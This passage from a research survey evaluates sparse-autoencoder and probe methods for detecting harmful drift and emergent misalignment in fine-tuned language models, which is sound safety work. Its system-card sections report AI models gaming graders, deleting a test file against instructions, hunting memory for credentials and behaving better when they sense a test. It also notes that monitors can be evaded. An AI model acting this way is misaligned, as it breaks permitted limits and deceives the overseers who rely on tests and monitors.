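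Xu and colleagues also ran the method backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and found similar patterns, which is good evidence that the order of refitting does not create them. But the SAE receives extra training in both orders, so the test can't measure how far the directions would have turned if the model had stayed the same.

The same question applies to other methods based on refitting. Bricken and colleagues continued training an SAE and looked for sleeper-agent behaviour in the features that rotated. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* repeated their approach on a 33-million-parameter model, using crosscoders that cover all layers of one model.

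### Refitting on an unchanged model

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, published anonymously in 2026 for peer review, measures the effect of refitting directly. Its authors fine-tuned a small model on school mathematics in five ways and refitted SAEs at every checkpoint, much as in SAE-Track. They then added a null step, in which they took the SAE for the original model and trained it further with the same recipe on activations from the same, unchanged model. Any drift in the null step must come from retraining the SAE. The share of measured drift that retraining can explain is therefore

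$$\text{retraining share} = \frac{\text{drift after refitting on the unchanged model}}{\text{drift after refitting on the fine-tuned model}}.$$

For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, retraining alone accounted for 95.1 percent of the average drift in feature direction. After an adjustment for dead features, whose directions no longer move, the share was 91.3 percent.

The remaining 5 to 9 percent is a reasonable estimate of the model's own contribution only if the two effects add up. For directions of length one, the squared distance between the old and the new direction equals $2\delta_i$. Suppose retraining moves a direction by a vector $r$ and the change in the model moves it by $m$. The squared distance is then

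$$\lVert r + m \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 + \lVert m \rVert^2 + 2\, r \cdot m.$$

The two contributions add up if $r$ and $m$ are perpendicular, and unrelated movements in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If fine-tuning tends to push features in the same direction as further SAE training, the last term is positive and the calculation is no longer exact.

A small remainder can still contain useful information. If researchers repeat the fit with new seeds, random effects of retraining should shift a feature in a different direction each time, whereas a real change in the model should shift it in the same direction. The published files include feature directions from four seeds each for the fine-tuned and the unchanged model at layer 18, so others can make this comparison.

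The authors are anonymous, so readers can't consider their record or affiliations, but they have published the SAEs, training logs, tables and code behind their figures. They state that they repeated the SAE training with new seeds but did not repeat the fine-tuning. They also state that they do not interpret results from layer 23, where the average activation dominates and no SAE reconstructed the activations acceptably.

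Their main result fits the lag between reconstruction and feature directions that Liu and *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describe. The feature directions of an SAE that looks finished may therefore keep changing if researchers train it further.

The 95 percent figure doesn't carry over directly to Xu and colleagues' work. They studied models learning language from scratch, which changes activations far more than fine-tuning does, so retraining the SAE probably explains a smaller share of the drift they measured. Still, retraining is a serious alternative explanation for one of their results. If a feature's direction keeps turning after its meaning has settled, the SAE may be changing while the model's representation of the concept stays the same.

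Refitting can also make drift look too small. In a chain of refitted SAEs, each direction starts where it ended in the previous SAE. It may stay there, as directions did in the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, because the encoder can adapt to the new model instead. A high cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that the model still represents the same concept in the same direction.

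### New features and the limits of each method

The methods differ most in how they treat a feature that the earlier model did not have.

| Method | What can be mistaken for drift | What happens to a new feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAE from the earlier version, frozen | Scores that cross a threshold | It appears as old features or as reconstruction error |
| One SAE trained on all versions, then frozen | Scores that cross a threshold | It can get its own direction if it is common enough in the pooled data |
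| SAE refitted for each version | Further training of the SAE | It can take over an unused feature or replace an old one |

A frozen SAE from the earlier version has no features for anything new, so it can show little except that fine-tuning reuses old features. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on both versions of Gemma-2-2B and found features that seemed specific to the chat version. Fine-tuning could mostly recombine old features and still add a few important new ones.

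Average reconstruction error is a poor way to find those few. Suppose a new concept occurs on one token in 10,000, and half the variance on those tokens falls outside the dictionary. Unexplained variance would rise by about 0.00005. In Du and colleagues' experiment it rose by 0.018, or 360 times as much, without any sign of a new concept.

Pooling data from all checkpoints improves the chances that the dictionary captures a feature, but it dilutes rare ones. If a concept appears only in the last of 13 checkpoints, on 1 percent of that checkpoint's tokens, it makes up less than 0.08 percent of the pooled data. The method also requires all versions to be available before training. When a developer releases another version, evaluators must either keep a dictionary that was not trained on it or train a new dictionary and relabel its features.

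In a refitted SAE, a new concept can get its own direction but take the number of an existing feature. The evaluator would see that a familiar feature's direction had changed and might attribute this to retraining. Similarly, Du and colleagues consider SAE-Track poorly suited to finding new features because each dictionary inherits its features from the previous one. *Learning to Read Out* offers a compromise, with one set of feature numbers for all checkpoints but a separate encoder and decoder for each. This method describes early and late checkpoints equally well but needs many more parameters.

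For a fine-tuned model, an evaluator could begin with the frozen SAE, since retraining can't affect its results, and record each feature's frequency, strength and correlation. If the tokens with the largest reconstruction errors had something in common, the evaluator could refit the SAE on the new version and run a null step for comparison. The evaluator could then read the passages that activate the features that moved more than they did in the null step.

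To measure how often this would catch a new feature, researchers need a model whose new features they know in advance. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark built for this purpose but report no results from it.

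## Whether drift can warn of danger

The feature drift that Krampis and colleagues want to monitor can have several causes. The developer may update the model's weights or let a customer fine-tune them. Users may start sending different requests. In a long conversation, the accumulated text may also shift the model's activations from one turn to the next. Only updates and fine-tuning change the model itself. The other causes can also be dangerous, but they call for a different kind of monitoring.

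### Changes in the model, the inputs and the conversation

Compressing a model changes its weights, and in Duan's experiments it also altered features. Changes in the inputs are easy to confuse with changes in the model, partly because "feature" means an input variable in most of machine learning. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, therefore uses "feature drift" for changes in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in the relation between inputs and correct outcomes. For example, a new medical guideline can make a model's usual answer wrong even though neither the model nor the questions have changed. Comparing the model's activations before and after the guideline would not reveal this.

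*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) studies drift within a conversation, such as a billing assistant that strays into legal advice. Mallagundla and Patel trained small classifiers on SAE features from two Gemma 3 models to assign one of seven topics to each token as the model writes it. The models' weights stayed fixed, so any change in the features came from the text. A monitor like this can catch a conversation going wrong, but it does not compare versions of a model.

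Suppose a feature is active on 30 percent of medical prompts and 2 percent of all others. Its overall rate depends on the mix of prompts:

| Situation | Share of medical prompts | Rate on medical prompts | Rate on other prompts | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original traffic | 10% | 30% | 2% | 4.8% |
| Original model, more medical traffic | 40% | 30% | 2% | 13.2% |
| Updated model, less medical traffic | 20% | 58% | 2% | 13.2% |

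Between the first two rows, the overall rate almost triples even though the model doesn't change. Between the last two, the feature's rate on medical prompts nearly doubles, but the overall rate doesn't reveal this because medical traffic falls. A dashboard showing only the overall rate would raise a false alarm in the first case and miss a real change in the second.

Sorting the traffic by subject helps only partly, because the prompts within a subject can also change. If users with medical questions move from asking about colds to asking about overdoses, the rate on medical prompts may rise even though the model is the same.

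### Replaying fixed prompts

Evaluators can avoid the problem of changed inputs by storing a set of prompts and running it through every version of the model. A language model's activation at a token depends only on its weights and the text up to that token, so if the text is identical, any difference in activations must come from the model, apart from small numerical differences between machines. *From Weights to Features* measures drift in this way, using a frozen SAE and a fixed set of inputs. To study features that are active while the model answers, evaluators have to store the answers as well, because the texts would differ if each version wrote its own.

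A fixed set of prompts can miss changes that appear only on other prompts. If a feature is active on one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 115 prompts has about a 1 percent chance of containing one that activates it. A sleeper agent could look unchanged on every stored prompt that lacks its trigger. Evaluators can add prompts about known dangers, and long conversations for problems that develop over many turns. They can also run a sample of recent traffic through both the old and new versions of the model. This keeps the test current but requires access to the old version and permission to reuse the conversations.

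Even on the right prompts, stable activity doesn't guarantee that a feature still does the same thing. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied features for people's names in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct name. When the prompts contained new names or unfamiliar wording, the features stayed active in much the same way, but their effect on the model's prediction weakened substantially. This experiment changed the inputs but not the weights. If updating the weights can have the same effect, evaluators would miss it by measuring only feature activity, and would have to repeat a few steering tests on each version of the model.

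### From drift to danger

Suppose an evaluator replays the prompts and finds that a feature's activity has doubled. This is evidence of danger only if the change is larger than harmless updates usually cause and researchers have linked that feature, or that pattern of change, to harm in comparable models. It is an early warning only if it also appears before ordinary tests reveal the harmful behaviour.

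Harmless training can cause large drift. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, training on sentence inference changed the SAE's output more than training on refusals did. A change in a feature with a suspicious label is better evidence of danger than the amount of drift, but Arditi and Chen found that persona features became more active even after training on good medical advice.

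Concluding that a model is safe because nothing has drifted is riskier. Drift would reveal a danger only if the danger changed the model's activations on the stored prompts, at a layer the evaluator monitors, in a form that the SAE can represent.

### Detecting a small share of harmful training data

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, tests whether a single number can reveal that someone has mixed harmful examples into a model's fine-tuning data. The evaluator needs the original model, the fine-tuned model and 10 to 30 prompts, but no examples of harmful behaviour. For each prompt $x$, the method takes the difference between the two models' activations at the last token,

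$$\Delta h(x) = h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x),$$

and passes it through an SAE trained on the original model. It sets to zero a group of features that mostly reflect style and formatting, and decodes the rest. The score is the squared length of the result:

$$S(x) = \lVert \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{mask}(\mathrm{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))) \rVert^2.$$

The alarm goes off if the average score is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless fine-tuning.

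In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on medical advice of which 1 to 20 percent was harmful. The reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 1.000 at every share, including 1 percent. A check of generated text found no harm when the share was below 7.5 percent. When Parekh replaced the harmful advice with a harmless legal persona or random tokens, the AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance, so the score doesn't respond to just any change in the training data.

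These controls are the most encouraging part of the study, because false alarms from harmless updates are the main problem for drift monitoring. But the score hardly depended on the share of harmful data. The gap between contaminated and clean cases was 3.28 standard deviations at 1 percent harmful data, 2.99 at 10 percent and 3.67 at 20 percent. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share, which doesn't fit these figures. A few harmful examples may be enough to cause the whole shift, or the score may respond to some other difference between the contaminated and clean training runs. Testing harmless medical answers written in the same way as the harmful ones would help show which explanation is right.

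The perfect scores may also depend on the sample. If scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a gap of 3.28 standard deviations would put about 10 percent of contaminated cases below the alarm threshold, but Parekh reports no such cases.

The result at 1 percent comes from the Qwen model alone, although the abstract attributes it to four architectures. Parekh tested the other three models, which have between 1 and 2 billion parameters, at 5 or 10 percent. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B also gave AUROCs of at least 0.95, but SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82, which Parekh attributes to its scores varying much more after harmless fine-tuning. Nobody has tested the method on a model close in size to those that large developers deploy.

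It is also unclear how much the SAE contributes. Parekh compared several scores on a related task, distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones:

| Method | Needs labelled examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation difference | No | 0.88 |
| Largest entries of the difference, without an SAE | No | 0.88 |
| CANARY | No | 0.96 |
| Divergence between the models' next-token predictions | No | 0.96 |
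| Linear probe | Yes | 1.00 |

The SAE improves on the raw activations, but comparing the two models' predictions works equally well. Parekh argues that an SAE also shows which features changed, which helps an evaluator who has to investigate an alarm. However, the paper does not report how well the divergence measure detects 1 percent contamination. Comparing predictions doesn't require the model to write a harmful answer, so it might detect contamination that a check of generated text misses.

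Base-model SAEs reconstructed activation differences very poorly in Prasanth K's experiment, so the SAE may not isolate meaningful changes as cleanly as the method assumes. CANARY could still work as an alarm, but evaluators should use steering to confirm that the features it flags matter.

### Tracking seven traits during fine-tuning

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) chose in advance to monitor seven directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They found each direction without needing an SAE, by using system prompts to tell the original model either to show the trait or to do the opposite, then taking the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

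At each checkpoint $k$, they run 115 fixed prompts through the model and average the activations at the last token of each prompt, which gives $\bar h^{(k)}$. The drift along the direction $d_t$ of trait $t$ is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big) \cdot d_t.$$

A separate regression for each model predicts the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. To measure the true share, the researchers had the model answer 72 open questions and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 percent of its gradable answers were misaligned.

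They used adapters to fine-tune four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and fitted the regressions on four datasets. They then tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 percent) and raised false alarms on 5 of the other 251 (2.0 percent). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous.

This is strong evidence that activations can reveal emergent misalignment from training data the monitor has not seen. But the 468 checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, so they are not independent. The labels are also uncertain near the boundary. A checkpoint with 72 gradable answers is labelled safe if four are misaligned and dangerous if five are.

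The monitor seldom gave early warning. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behavioural test crossed 6 percent. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. The monitor's main practical benefit is that it takes less computation, because it needs only the activations on 115 prompts, while a behavioural test requires the model to write answers and another model to grade them.

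### The same amount of drift, but different behaviour

About 79 percent of the variation in drift lay along one axis, which mainly combines lower harmlessness and helpfulness with greater power-seeking. Monitoring only the distance a model moves along this axis can miss large differences in behavior. Two runs of Llama 3.1 8B moved equally far along it, but the model gave misaligned answers 4.0 percent of the time after training on insecure code and 29.2 percent of the time after training on subtle misinformation. The two runs had different profiles across the seven traits, which cannot be seen from the distance alone.

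A controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. Nghiem and colleagues trained copies of each model on the same 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, paired with either reckless or safety-conscious answers. The safety-conscious training moved Llama 72 percent as far as the reckless training did, and Qwen 65 percent as far. But in all four models, at most 0.5 percent of answers were misaligned after safety-conscious training, compared with 7 to 26 percent after reckless training. Using all seven traits, the monitor missed 6.2 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9 percent of the others.

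An evaluator can't tell whether a model has become dangerous just from how much it has changed. The direction of the change is more informative if researchers have already seen which directions go with harm.

### A weak test of sparse autoencoders

The same study compares the seven traits with an SAE and with simpler measures. The table includes all three kinds of regression that the researchers tried with the SAE:

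| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Length of the average activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE features, linear regression | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| SAE features, random forest | 40.1% | 2.0% | 0.963 |
| SAE features, boosted trees | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

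The SAE looks poor, but the test is weak evidence about full-size SAEs. This SAE had 256 features for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, and took a few seconds to train on a small sample. Wang and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features.

The researchers also averaged the activations over all 115 prompts before encoding them. A concept present at strength 5 on only one prompt would have a strength of just 0.04 in the average. An SAE can pick out concepts present on only a few tokens, but averaging first removes most of that benefit.

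Part of the gap comes from the threshold. With boosted trees, the SAE's AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.989 for the seven traits, so it ranked the checkpoints almost as well. But its predictions for many dangerous checkpoints were below the 6 percent alarm level. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. A fair comparison would use a large SAE, encode each token before averaging, and set each method's threshold on separate data.

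### Predicting the side effects of fine-tuning

The seven traits cover only harms that the researchers thought of in advance. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looks more broadly for side effects. Its method, MNEME, trains a crosscoder on the activations of the original and fine-tuned models as both process about 200 million tokens of general web text or chats. It then identifies features that have become stronger or weaker, has a language model describe them, and groups the descriptions by subject or kind of harm. It doesn't need the fine-tuning data, which an outside evaluator often can't get.

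In one test, the researchers made three models unlearn hazardous knowledge, then tried to identify which other subjects the models had become worse at. For example, removing dangerous biology can also damage a model's knowledge of chemistry. The paper's text reports scores of 92 to 98 percent on this test, compared with 47 percent for random guessing, but its chart shows 88 percent for the model that scored 98 in the text.

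The researchers call this score accuracy, but they define it as

$$\frac{\text{damaged subjects that the method identified}}{\text{all damaged subjects}}.$$

The score does not measure false alarms, since a method that named every subject would score 100 percent. False alarms matter a great deal when someone has to check each update.

MNEME was tested for emergent misalignment on a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on insecure code. It identified 68.2 percent of the harmful categories and reported no wrong ones. GPT-4o, guessing the categories from the subject of the fine-tuning, identified 27.9 percent. After ordinary instruction training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which can weaken a model's safety training, GPT-4o's guesses did slightly better than MNEME, with 94.1 against 92.9 percent. Evaluators should start with such a guess, which takes little effort, and then check what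 the crosscoder adds.

The introduction gives 50 percent for emergent misalignment and 85 percent for ordinary instruction training, which conflicts with the much higher results reported later. Kassem and colleagues note that their findings are correlational, so a feature that became stronger may not have caused the behaviour. MNEME is most plausibly useful for choosing which behavioural tests to run after an update. The experiments don't show that it can distinguish a dangerous update from a safe one, because the researchers already knew that each model had deteriorated.

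### Traces that the features leave out

Any monitor that uses only SAE features ignores the reconstruction error, which is the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* examines whether this error contains evidence of what a model learned in fine-tuning. The study trains separate detectors on the reconstruction and the error to tell whether a document was in the fine-tuning data.

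Detection was weaker on the reconstruction, and much of the lost evidence was still in the reconstruction error. Detectors trained on the error outperformed those trained on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six architecture families. Differences in document length, word choice or activation size did not explain the result.

In this case, fine-tuning left more usable evidence in the reconstruction error than in the features. The evidence helped recognize training documents rather than dangers, and a memorized document may not affect the model's behavior, but a harmful change could also leave more evidence in the error. Monitoring the error as well as the features would make such a change harder to miss. This takes almost no extra work, since an evaluator who has computed the reconstruction can get the error by subtraction. However, the error has no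 labels, so an alarm based on it doesn't show what has changed.

### What an alarm threshold needs

Evaluators should set the threshold using harmless updates of the same kind as those they will monitor. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models on ordinary instructions for 626 steps, harmless changes accumulated, and an alarm based only on distance along the main axis wrongly flagged about 69 percent of the checkpoints. The type of training also matters. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of training adapters, the seven-trait monitor missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold. Choosing a new threshold with hindsight reduced this to 9 percent.

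If evaluators refit the SAE for each model version, they must also refit it in their harmless comparisons, because refitting alone can cause most of the measured drift.

A few harmless updates aren't enough to estimate the rate of false alarms precisely. If 20 of them produce no alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Monitoring more features also produces more false alarms. If changes are normally distributed and the alarm threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, about 2.3 percent of features would exceed it by chance. An evaluator who monitored 1,000 features would then see about 23 false alarms after each harmless update.

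The monitor also needs examples of harmful training to distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift. When Nghiem and colleagues fitted the regressions without any datasets of harmful advice, the monitor missed 7.6 percent of the dangerous checkpoints in runs on such advice. When they also left out the dataset on extreme sports, it missed 68 percent, because three of the four models then had few or no dangerous checkpoints in the data used for fitting. A monitor fitted on smaller models did not always work on a larger one. It caught every dangerous checkpoint of Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but none of Qwen 2.5 14B's. Refitting it on data from Qwen 2.5 14B reduced the misses to 16 percent.

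The reference version must also be trustworthy. In another test, the researchers started with models that were already misaligned, and the alarm never went off. Drift measures change from the reference version, so it can't reveal a fault that version already had. CANARY likewise requires a trusted original model.

As with matches to a catalogue, most alarms can be false if dangerous updates are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 updates are dangerous, and the monitor misses 1.8 percent of these and wrongly flags 2.0 percent of the rest. It would catch almost all ten but also raise about 20 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms would be correct. In the experiment, where almost half of the checkpoints were dangerous, 213 of 218 alarms were correct.

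Whether this is acceptable depends on the cost of each kind of error. If a share $\pi$ of cases is dangerous, the monitor misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, and the two errors cost $C_m$ and $C_f$, the expected cost per case is

$$\pi\, m\, C_m + (1 - \pi)\, f\, C_f.$$

Munigety applied this reasoning to the GPT-2 name features as monitors of a system that drafts replies to customers. If 2 percent of replies contained an error, a missed error cost $50 and a false alarm cost $0.42, the best threshold would reduce the expected cost from $1,000 to about $9 per thousand replies. The dollar amounts are invented, but an operator using the method must state how much a miss would cost. The harm from missing a dangerous model update could be enormous and hard to estimate, which favours a low threshold despite the many false alarms it would cause.

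Evaluators can tolerate those false alarms if each one only triggers a behavioural test. In the example with 1,000 updates, they would run about 30 full tests. Nghiem and colleagues recommend this use. It saves work, but a model whose fault stays hidden during the behavioural test would still pass. People who know how an activation monitor works may also be able to evade it.

### Monitoring live systems

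No one appears to have published a test of feature-drift monitoring on a deployed language model. The experiments with CANARY, the seven traits and MNEME all use models that the researchers fine-tuned for the purpose.

Developers monitor activations in live systems for purposes other than detecting drift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini. These probes detect misuse, and the experiments concerned requests for help with cyberattacks. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes classifiers built on SAE features that find personal data in text handled by Rakuten's AI agents. Both monitors look for a property of the current text and don't compare versions of the model, but they show that collecting activations during normal operation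 is practical.

A monitor can also become less reliable when its inputs change. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs performed badly when the inputs changed from short texts to long ones. New designs handled the longer texts, but the probes also needed varied training data to work well in other situations. The evidence on SAE-based classifiers is mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test prompts were in another language or had altered names. Goodfire found that they transferred from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Evaluators using a live drift monitor would therefore need to check the monitor's accuracy regularly, as well as the model.

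Developers are best placed to run a first test, because they have the old versions, the activations and a steady supply of updates. They could run a drift monitor alongside their usual release tests for a year without acting on its alarms. Most updates would probably be harmless and would provide the comparison data needed to set an alarm threshold. To measure how often the monitor misses dangerous versions, the developers would have to include some deliberately faulty ones that never reach users.

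## Sparse autoencoders in release assessments, compared with other tools

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests it and publishes the results in a system card. Anthropic has used SAEs in several of these assessments. Its system cards describe where the features came from and what evaluators learned from them, so they are directly relevant to the proposal by Krampis and colleagues.

### Following Claude Sonnet 4.5 through training

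Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an audit of the model's internals, which the company believed was the first such audit of a leading model before release. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints. Then they ran several sets of text through an early checkpoint and the final model, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose from the first to the second.

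Four of the sets contained scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone or falsifying records. The features that rose most on these sets included one each for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. The researchers took this as a sign of growing evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

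The four features filled 10 of the 40 places in the top-ten lists for these scenarios. Formatting features, such as those for colons in structured data, filled many of the other places. People had replaced the automatic labels of all four features with ones they wrote themselves, so the finding required some human interpretation as well as a ranking. Feature activity also changed a lot on random chat questions, but mostly in features for the layout of a conversation, and it hardly changed on ordinary documents.

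For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activity on the prompts alone, so the model's remarks about being in a test could not have caused the rise. For the other three, they included the model's answers, so such remarks could have caused it.

The researchers also compared the models' outputs, using a method called logit diff amplification. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and higher scores make a token more likely. The method exaggerates whatever has changed between an old and a new model:

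$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose a model can either carry on with a task or remark that the situation looks like a test. The old model scores these options 4 and 0, so it makes the remark about 2 percent of the time. The new model scores them 4 and 2, which raises the rate to 12 percent. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified scores are 4 and 4, and the rate is 50 percent. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the amplified model mentioned being tested more often, and often earlier in its answer. This supports the SAE finding without using an SAE, and it compares two generations of a model, which the SAE comparison did not.

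### From a rising feature to a change in behaviour

The researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness to test whether that awareness made the model behave better. They used ten SAE features and four contrast directions. A contrast direction is the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one.

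Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80 of 100 tempting scenarios and misbehaved in none. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often. Steering away from some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8 or 9 percent of scenarios, compared with about 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 without steering. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect was not simply damage from altering the activations.

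The effect varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of the model's good behaviour but not all of it.

The experiment also allows a rough comparison between SAE features and a much simpler tool. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and a direction contrasting fictional with real scenarios both increased several kinds of bad behaviour. Finding the contrast direction took two short sentences rather than a trained SAE. But the researchers had to know what to contrast, and they had looked into evaluation awareness partly because of the feature rankings and partly because the model had begun to mention it openly.

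The features were much less useful for predicting behaviour. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from the earlier checkpoint and excluded those that mentioned testing. In the rest, the activity of the four features distinguished good answers from bad ones only slightly better than chance. An evaluator could use these features to learn why a model behaves well on a test, but an alarm based on them would often be wrong.

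### Flagging training transcripts

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists SAE features among several tools for investigating particular behaviours. The others include attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an output, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words.

Anthropic began to use features on a larger scale with Claude Mythos Preview, to search training transcripts for problematic behaviour. The researchers listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. For each concept, an automated pipeline generated pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, and the researchers looked for features that distinguished them. They then recorded each feature's highest activity in each transcript and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1 percent of a comparison set.

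To reduce false alarms, Anthropic had Claude group the flagged transcripts and remove groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained.

In one of the flagged transcripts, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt was active while it planned this. The flag also led the researchers to the cause, a bug in the training task.

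Anthropic sometimes fixed problems found this way, but it never rewarded or penalised the model for the activity of its features. Such training could teach a model to misbehave without activating the features, which would make them useless as warning signs. Anthropic used similar monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7.

Steering showed that the activity of a dangerous-sounding feature is an unreliable measure of danger. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it lacked. Turning down a feature for unsafe and risky code kept the model to ordinary methods. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model more often recognised the action as unsafe and refused. In other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely, but a larger one made it less likely. In Weng and colleagues' example of the request in Hindi, safety-related features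 weakened and the model gave a harmful answer, which fits the same pattern.

The SAE also missed signs of grader awareness that another tool detected. Mythos Preview was told to fix failing tests without modifying any test files, but it deleted one. The other tool, which describes activations in words, indicated on about a tenth of the transcript's tokens that the model was considering how a grader would react, though the model never wrote this down. SAE features for knowingly breaking rules were active, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They suspect that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

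### New features for each model

For both Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a new SAE on a checkpoint of the model under evaluation and reused its features only on other checkpoints from the same training. Reusing features this way is easier than the transfer that Krampis and colleagues propose, because the checkpoints share an architecture and most of their training.

Even over that short distance, the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during Mythos Preview's post-training. The researchers found no clear relation between how strongly steering with a feature affected behaviour and how much that feature's activity had changed. They had more success tracing bad behaviour to its source by searching the training data for telltale phrases. The checks reported for Sonnet 4.5, stable reconstruction and sparsity, would not reveal that a feature's effect had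 changed.

The list of concepts used for Mythos Preview is easier to reuse in a new model than the features are. A developer can keep the list and the example texts and repeat the search for features in the next model, much as the Qwen team searched for features of toxic text. The developer still has to train an SAE for that model.

### Too many features to read

In *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic interpretability researchers Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) also describe two problems that make SAEs awkward to use on real transcripts. An SAE lists the active features separately for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these features concern grammar or word choice, which rarely matter for safety.

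To address this, they average the activations over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and train an SAE on the averages. If 100 features are active at a time, a 500-token turn gives 50,000 feature activations with an ordinary SAE and 100 with a turn-averaged one.

Der and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE and a turn-averaged SAE on a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using many chats. In one example, the assistant wrongly claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A reviewer would want to know about the wrong answer.

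They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the two lists of features. It chose the turn-averaged list as the better full description of a turn 77 percent of the time. When it used the features to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with the turn-averaged list and 95 percent with the ordinary list, compared with 10 percent by chance. Ordinary features are better for this task because they often identify specific words.

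As in the trait-space comparison, averaging can hide a concept that appears only briefly. The transcript monitor for Mythos Preview used each feature's highest activity, which keeps brief concepts detectable. A turn-averaged SAE therefore seems better for summarising the character of a long conversation, and an ordinary SAE for catching a single dangerous command.

Averaging over each turn could also make models easier to compare. A message begins and ends in the same place for every model, so researchers could pair two models' activations by turn without first aligning their tokens. Der and colleagues tested only one model, so it is unknown whether turn-averaged features match better between models.

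### The case for simpler tools

Sceptics accept that SAE features can be informative, but argue that a simpler method usually works at least as well. The clearest comparison is with probes, because an SAE-based classifier and an ordinary probe can be tested on the same labelled property.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE-based probes with simpler methods on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which SAEs ought to help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. If an SAE has already separated a model's activity into meaningful concepts, a probe should need fewer examples to find the right one. SAE-based probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results. The researchers also used SAEs to find faults in datasets, but simple methods could do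 that too.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. In its tests on detecting harmful requests, ordinary linear probes beat probes built on a few SAE features, particularly on prompts unlike the training data. The team reported negative results and a decision to give SAE research lower priority. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* lists that report among the main critiques of SAEs and estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work full time on such methods.

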